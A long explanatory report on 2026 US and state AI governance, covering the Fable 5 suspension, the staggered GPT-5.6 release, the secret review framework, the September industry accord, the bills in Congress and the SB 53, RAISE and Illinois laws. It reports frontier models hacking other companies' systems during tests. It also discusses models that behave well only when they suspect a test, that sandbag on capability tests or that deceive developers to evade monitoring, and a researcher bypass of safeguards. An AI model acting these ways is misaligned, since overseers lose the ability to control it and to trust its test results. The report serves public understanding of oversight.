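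Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and found that it blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. However, it also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this accurately describes CAISI's view, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide suspension. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) pointed out that it was also unclear how the changes dealt with the department's concern about foreign users.

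In July the House Committee on Foreign Affairs questioned Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that had drafted Biden's reporting rule. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the decision to restrict Anthropic's models and were not legally required to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He added that such assessments were CAISI's job.

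### Who chose the first users of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and at first released them only to a small group of customers. Accounts differ on who picked the group.

OpenAI wrote that, at the government's request, it was starting with "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". This suggests that the company chose the customers and then told officials who they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case, which would give the government a larger role. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI shared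 names and the government gave feedback. It also reports, citing OpenAI, that the government had approved the first customers.

OpenAI seems to have proposed the customers, and the government seems to have made the final decision. It is not known whether officials rejected any customers or what criteria they used.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic, but said that it should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI did not place GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models, in its most dangerous class. In tests against Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The government still asked for the restriction, five weeks before the order's deadline for the framework meant to govern such requests.

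### The August framework

The three departments had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the finished document with companies.

The White House has not published the framework, so what outsiders know of it comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. Several described its contents to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

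- **Coverage.** A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- **Security.** During the 30-day review, models stay in high-security environments, few employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does.
- **Reviewers.** Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.
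- **Timing.** Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, in preference to early versions.

The definition is looser than the one in the order, which refers only to hacking ability and leaves the threshold to a classified test. Testing shortly before launch makes sense because results from an early version may not hold for the finished product. But a company that learns of a serious problem at that stage has less time to fix it and more reason to resist a delay. The strict storage rules have a practical basis. In the week of the meeting, Meta became the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

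#### Open-weight models

The framework does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also states that it does not restrict these models after their release.

This is a large gap. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers it controlled, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have already copied. Users can also remove the safeguards from their own copies. A check before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

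The administration may fill part of the gap. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering whether to include open-weight models. Including them might work for American developers, but many of the leading open models are Chinese. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", as a person familiar with the discussions put it, and Chinese companies have little reason to want that.

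### Whether companies can refuse

Several critics think the scheme is voluntary in name only. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was using existing powers to create "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, wrote of an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules".

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for this view. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. The official in charge of export controls was thus presenting them as the alternative to the voluntary framework. Lutnick's wording also supports this view. When he lifted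 the controls, he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law requires approval for a new model.

Other evidence counts against this view. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026, all before anyone had used export controls on a model. These companies evidently saw some benefit in taking part. Anthropic had also let the government test Fable 5 before its release, so the suspension was not a punishment for refusing review. If anything, the episode weakens the incentive to cooperate, because cooperation did not protect Anthropic. The threat of export controls also rests on a disputed reading of export law, so a company that challenged it in court might win.

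Winning in court would take time, though, and a frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in a few months. Anthropic objected to the directive but still shut its models down the same day. A developer of closed models with customers abroad can legally refuse a review, but it has no good way to estimate the risk of doing so. "Voluntary in name only" fairly describes such a developer's position. The phrase does not fit developers of open models, whom the framework leaves out, or companies with less advanced systems, who may want a review and be unable to get one.

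In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bills in Congress would make testing compulsory, but none had become law when the framework was being developed.

### The dispute over secrecy

There is a good case for classifying the benchmark. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay below the threshold. A hostile government could learn which attacks American officials think AI can now carry out.

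The order does not classify the framework, however. Nor does it require the framework's publication, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes. The official who spoke to Axios on 3 August said that the White House would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified. In saying so, the official asserted a right to withhold the document but gave no reason for doing so.

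The administration's argument about speed is stronger. The order's stated aim is to get "the best and most secure technology" into use rapidly, and Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Formal rules are slow to make. The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose Biden's reporting rule and never finished it, whereas Lutnick could act within days of a model's release. With GPT-5.6, officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments had access to the model, and a long public process would have defeated that purpose. But publishing a framework that already exists would not slow down a review.

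Critics on the left and right want the framework published. In September, more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House to ask for its release (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the White House meetings. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had noted in August that a company that has not had a briefing must decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it doesn't know. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the names of the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result.

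The choice of partners also has commercial consequences. If a bank or software company gets a powerful model weeks before its rivals, it can repair its systems first and may find other uses for the model. Nolan reports that critics warn Washington may be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the ...".

Members of Congress have complained more broadly about fairness. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies when it should make rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

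Administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. Britain's AI Security Institute did publish its findings on Mythos Preview, so a government can evidently describe a model's hacking ability in public without giving attackers instructions.

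The Federation of American Scientists proposed a compromise in October that would leave the benchmark classified. Its main concern is that the NSA both writes the standard and judges models against it, so outsiders cannot catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for funding. Government officials would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

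The second proposal would cost little and address much of the complaint about favouritism. The first would take more time and money, as the federation admits, and would have to fit into a 30-day review. The assessors could catch technical errors, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might be slow to contradict the agency in public.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September. A month later, the federation still said that the standard for trusted partners had no public criteria.

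## The September 2026 accord on outside audits, and the bills to make testing compulsory

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a document of fewer than 400 words. Each company promised to monitor its own models and to hire an outsider to check the monitoring. Executive Order 14409 had already invited developers to a 30-day government review of their models' hacking ability. The accord also covers other risks, including biological and chemical threats, but the companies choose who examines them, and no law requires them to keep their promises. Meanwhile, members of Congress were drafting bills that would make safety duties compulsory.

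### The four commitments

The accord came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had hacked other companies or government agencies during what were meant to be controlled tests, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

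The idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before, according to Gold (2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). He then reportedly wrote the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Trump published the result as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", so the document goes by two names (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

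Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* prints most of the text. Each company agreed to do four things:

1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. This includes making sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
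2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to get faults fixed.
3. Bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to check the controls from outside.
4. Name an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The auditor only assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company plans to review 1% of what its models do during training, and does exactly that, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works, even though nobody looked at the other 99%. The accord sets no minimum standard for the controls and doesn't require the auditor to test the model itself.

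### Who signed

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Elon Musk was the sixth signatory, and news reports differ on whether his signature commits xAI or SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Musk signed as the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The promises therefore concern xAI's models, and SpaceX has to keep them. The White House listed SpaceX when it named the participants in December.

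Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Microsoft's decision is more surprising because it is developing its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What happens if a company breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He thought the audit was the strongest tool in the document but would not stop further incidents. He also thought companies would find it hard to ignore a public code while calls for regulation were growing.

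Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Under the text, each company would actually hire its own auditor, which creates a different problem because an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already doing some of these things, or had promised to.

There is still a case for outside audits. Duball cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before one of the hacking incidents, in which the victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. An internal team's warnings can be overruled. An outside auditor reporting to a board committee would at least give the directors a second source of information.

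Ordinary law also still applies. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident, and the plaintiffs say the company broke the state's law against unauthorised computer access. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such lawsuits can make a company pay for damage its model has done, whether or not the company kept the accord, but they don't require anyone to test the model beforehand.

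### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines. Trump assigned the follow-up to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It started work in October and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on dates, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists from the White House's statement.

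| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

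The board meeting is the least firm of these commitments. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" hold it, but that they "committed" to having the standards.

Auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company can meet every date without a completed audit. Oddly, each company also hires its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to check. The board committee may then hold its first meeting without an audit report.

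Under the accord, audit reports go to the board committee, and neither the government nor the public has a right to see them. The White House has not said who counts as independent, or whether an auditor may do other paid work for the same company. The standards are "internal", so each of the six companies could adopt different ones, and outsiders would learn little from a good report on one company about how it compares with the others. The accord does not oblige a company to delay a launch if an auditor finds a serious fault the week before.

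### What a clean test result can establish

Even a diligent auditor with full access and no deadline would face a statistical limit. Suppose the auditor goes beyond reviewing the controls and tests a model directly, asking it 1,000 times for help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses every time. The model might still comply with such requests, but too rarely for 1,000 attempts to reliably reveal it.

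Call the true failure rate *p*. If the trials are independent of one another, the probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 of them is:

(1 − p)^1000

The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the model could still fail up to about 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses. The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to tell. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure to lower it to one in a million.

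Whether a 0.3% failure rate is acceptable depends on the harm. A company could tolerate a model that gets three spreadsheets in a thousand wrong, but not one that gives three people in a thousand working instructions for a biological weapon.

The calculation also overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Attackers also don't choose their questions at random. They look for a request that works and repeat it, as anyone could have done with the method that Amazon's researchers used to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The average failure rate is a poor guide to how often someone who knows such a method will succeed.

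### Models that may behave differently in tests

Another assumption is that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, which may not be true if the model can tell it is in a test.

As an illustration, suppose that a model suspects a test in 96% of the auditor's 1,000 trials.

Suspicion may not change what the model does. But in the worst case, it always makes the model behave well, and the auditor can learn about normal use only from the 40 trials without suspicion. Even with no failures in those 40, the failure rate could still be about 7%, or 70,000 failures in a million uses. Running more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient way to get a better estimate, since 24 out of every 25 would be wasted.

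A model could also put less effort into some tasks without disclosing it. If it did so in a test of hacking skill, the auditor would underestimate the abilities of the model the company was about to release. An auditor could check for this by giving the model the same tasks under two descriptions, such as safety research and ordinary engineering, and comparing the results. Difficulty could not explain a large gap, because the tasks would be identical.

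#### Why testing is still worthwhile

Defenders of testing can reply that imperfect tests find real faults. A failed test is strong evidence of a problem even if the model suspected it was being tested, though a pass is only weak evidence of safety. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass without a million trials, and once Anthropic knew about it, the company could train a classifier to block it.

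Controls are also easier to examine than a model's inclinations. An auditor can read the logs to see whether monitoring was on during every training run, and can stage 200 fake break-ins and count the alerts. If the monitors catch all 200, the same shortcut gives a miss rate below about 1.5%. Real break-ins by a model that is trying to hide would probably be harder to spot than staged ones, so this figure is also optimistic. Still, a board would learn something definite from it, which is a good reason for the accord to have auditors look at controls.

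The reply seems right, but it supports using tests only to catch dangerous models. Tests are good at this but poor at certifying that a model is safe. The difference matters for legislation, because a law can let officials stop a model when testers find a danger, or it can require the developer to prove that there is none. Given the arithmetic, a developer would find it very hard to prove that a model has no rare, catastrophic failures.

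### The bills in Congress

The accord's last paragraph says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Members of both parties had been trying to write such a law for months.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were promoting a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in the House. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but also reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

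Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block the release of an AI model it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also place a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, who would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was leading the talks with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters based its report on two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks.

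On 19 November Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of another House bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more open about their work. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

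| | Who tests or checks | Who can stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| September accord | The company, and an auditor it hires | Only the company | Unaffected |
| Senate draft | In dispute | The government, with a right to challenge it in court | Overridden |
| SAFE AI Act outline | An outside party checks the company's work | The government, in an emergency | Kept, and states may go further |

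#### Who should test

Senators disagreed mainly over who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any deal must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maloy described the House proposal as bringing in "an outside set of eyes", which could mean a private auditor.

The best choice of examiner probably depends on the risk. Government testers can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a private firm would struggle to get. A private auditor is better placed to spend months inside a company, reading its logs and interviewing its staff. In either case, the examiner's independence depends on who chooses and pays it, and the accord lets the company do both.

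#### Who should be able to stop a release

Under the Senate draft, officials could block a model before release. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, but a stated right to go to court would improve on the private letter that took Fable 5 offline.

The power in the SAFE AI Act outline sounds narrower. Jacobs described it as a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Testing suits this kind of power, since officials would act on a danger that someone had found. The power would be less useful for a model that nobody had examined properly, so its effect would depend heavily on how thorough the outside check was. Maloy's view that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release suggests a heavier burden on developers, though it is easier for a company to show that it has done safety work than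 to show that its model is safe.

#### Whether state laws survive

The Senate draft would override state AI laws, which the administration had also tried to do by executive order. The usual argument for this is that companies can follow one national rule more easily than fifty state ones. But some states already impose binding duties on frontier developers, who would have fewer obligations if a weak federal law replaced those duties. It is unclear whether the Senate bill would do that, because the negotiators had not published a text when Reuters reported on their talks.

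The SAFE AI Act would set minimum federal requirements and let states add to them. Developers would face less uniform rules, but states could respond to new problems without waiting for Congress. Whether states keep that power could determine if either bill passes, since companies that accept federal requirements often want relief from state ones in return.

### What the companies and the opponents of mandates want

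On 9 September, almost three weeks before the accord, OpenAI called on Congress to require common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and monitoring for misaligned behaviour. It also wanted companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and to deploy only models that pass alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

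That is much more than OpenAI promised in the accord, which does not require evaluation before release. The company also supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states create a common standard that Congress later adopts. Stanciuc is sceptical, saying that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Large developers can afford testing teams and auditors more easily than small ones can. Requiring models to pass alignment evaluations also has a weakness, because a model that suspects it is being tested might pass for the wrong reason.

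In June, after the government made it withdraw Fable 5, Anthropic argued for a statutory process that would let officials block unsafe releases on clear technical grounds. Such a process would limit Anthropic but also protect it from another unexplained letter. At the White House in September, Amodei called the accord "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

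Google's position on compulsory testing is less definite. It agreed in May to let the government's testing centre examine its models, and it signed the accord in September. Both steps were voluntary, and neither commits Google to supporting any of the bills.

The most powerful opponent of a mandate is Trump, who said on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and that the United States was well ahead of China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president likewise praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but notes that other questions remain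 unanswered.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a more practical objection. He said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". This is a fair argument against writing particular tests into a statute, since a hard benchmark may be useless a year later, but a weaker one against a duty of care or a law that lets an agency update the tests. Jacobs said that the SAFE AI Act would "adapt as the technology changes", but the sponsors have not yet shown how.

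Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy have little time to introduce their bill in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so they will probably have to introduce it in the new Congress in January, when the six companies are due to put their own standards in place.

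## California's and New York's laws on frontier developers

While Congress has been drafting bills, three states have passed laws that bind the companies building the largest AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will phase in a similar law from the same day. In all three states, a large developer must write and publish its own safety rules. California and New York can penalise it for breaking those rules or for misleading the public about them.

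California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), before he signed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The governor's office promised that SB 53 would "boost innovation and protect public safety" (California Governor's Office, 2025, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*).

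### Who and what SB 53 covers

The enacted text, reproduced on the bill tracker GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and other later training. President Biden's reporting requirement for developers used the same threshold.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties fall on large developers. A hospital that puts a chatbot on its website has none of these duties. A firm that lightly retrains somebody else's model apparently has none either, because the developer itself must have used the compute or intend to use it.

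SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
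- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also leaves out lawful federal activity and information that is already public in much the same form.

The definition seems to exclude cyberattacks in which a criminal directs a model step by step through a break-in, however much damage the attack causes, because the criminal is providing human oversight. Executive Order 14409 is mainly about attacks of that kind, which limits the overlap between the federal and Californian schemes.

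### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews them before release, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights from theft. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

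Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report only has to give the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include all this in the system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. The state does not have to approve the report before the company publishes it.

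SB 53 also requires reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles earthquakes and wildfires. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
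4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Unlike release reports, these summaries can cover models that the public may never see. They are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

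### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects a "covered employee" from retaliation for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. In a lawsuit over retaliation, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

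California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a serious danger could still use California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects reports of illegal conduct. The new protection would be most useful when a model is dangerous but no one has broken a law.

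A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty covers missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and failure to follow the company's own framework. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and publish a basic report, but they aren't mentioned in the penalty clause.

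### New York and Illinois

Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 bring it close to California's law. The amended text from the New York State Senate uses the same definitions as California's law for a frontier model, a large developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident.

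| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement of owners and contacts every two years and share the regulator's costs |
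| Whistleblowers | Special protection for some employees | Nothing in the act |
| New duties without a new law | No general power to add them | The regulator may add reporting and publication duties |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

The biggest difference between the two laws may turn out to be that New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can add to developers' duties by asking for more information as models change. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the main definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

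The office is small. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, when Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026)). By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the state's attorney general, Letitia James, had announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

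On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act resembles California's and New York's laws but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later. The six companies that signed the September accord also promised an outside audit, but Illinois will require one by law.

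Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in all three states. The second description seems more accurate. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's as well, and few developers would give up three states that lawmakers estimate make up roughly 40% of the US market (Dougherty, 2026).

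### Letting companies write the rules

If a company's framework commits it to an outside test of any model that could help to make a biological weapon, it breaks SB 53 by releasing such a model without the test. A rival whose framework only promises to "consider" outside tests could release a similar model untested without breaking the law. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and calls for developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

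The main argument for this design is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which governments that act too early may lock in bad policy, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design the safeguards and makes them disclose what they did.

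The design also makes developers' earlier promises legally enforceable. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than bad publicity, but now the attorney general can sue it.

Critics reply that a company can set itself weak standards. It can also weaken them later, since SB 53 requires it to publish a reason for a change but doesn't require the reason to be sound. Because the company has 30 days to publish a change, it can even weaken its framework, release a model and publish the change afterwards. A worse problem is that the law gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easy to break and the breach is easy to prove.

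Earlier versions of SB 53 had more checks. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators addressed opposition by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. But legislators also broadened the incidents covered, from those with more than 100 deaths to those in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury.

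The loss of the audits seems the most serious of these cuts. SB 53 gives no official the right to inspect a company's records or test its models, so the state depends heavily on what companies and whistleblowers tell it. Ziosi and the co-authors defend the law as a "critical first step", but they also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. (One of them now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic.)

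Illinois's audits will help show whether companies keep their promises, but, like the audits under the September accord, they can't strengthen a weak framework. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), from May, would address weak frameworks directly by requiring the state's AI office to set minimum standards by July 2028 and review them every year. Officials could update the standards without a new statute, which would keep much of the flexibility that defenders of self-written rules want. The bill was still in committee in June.

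### SB 53 in its first year

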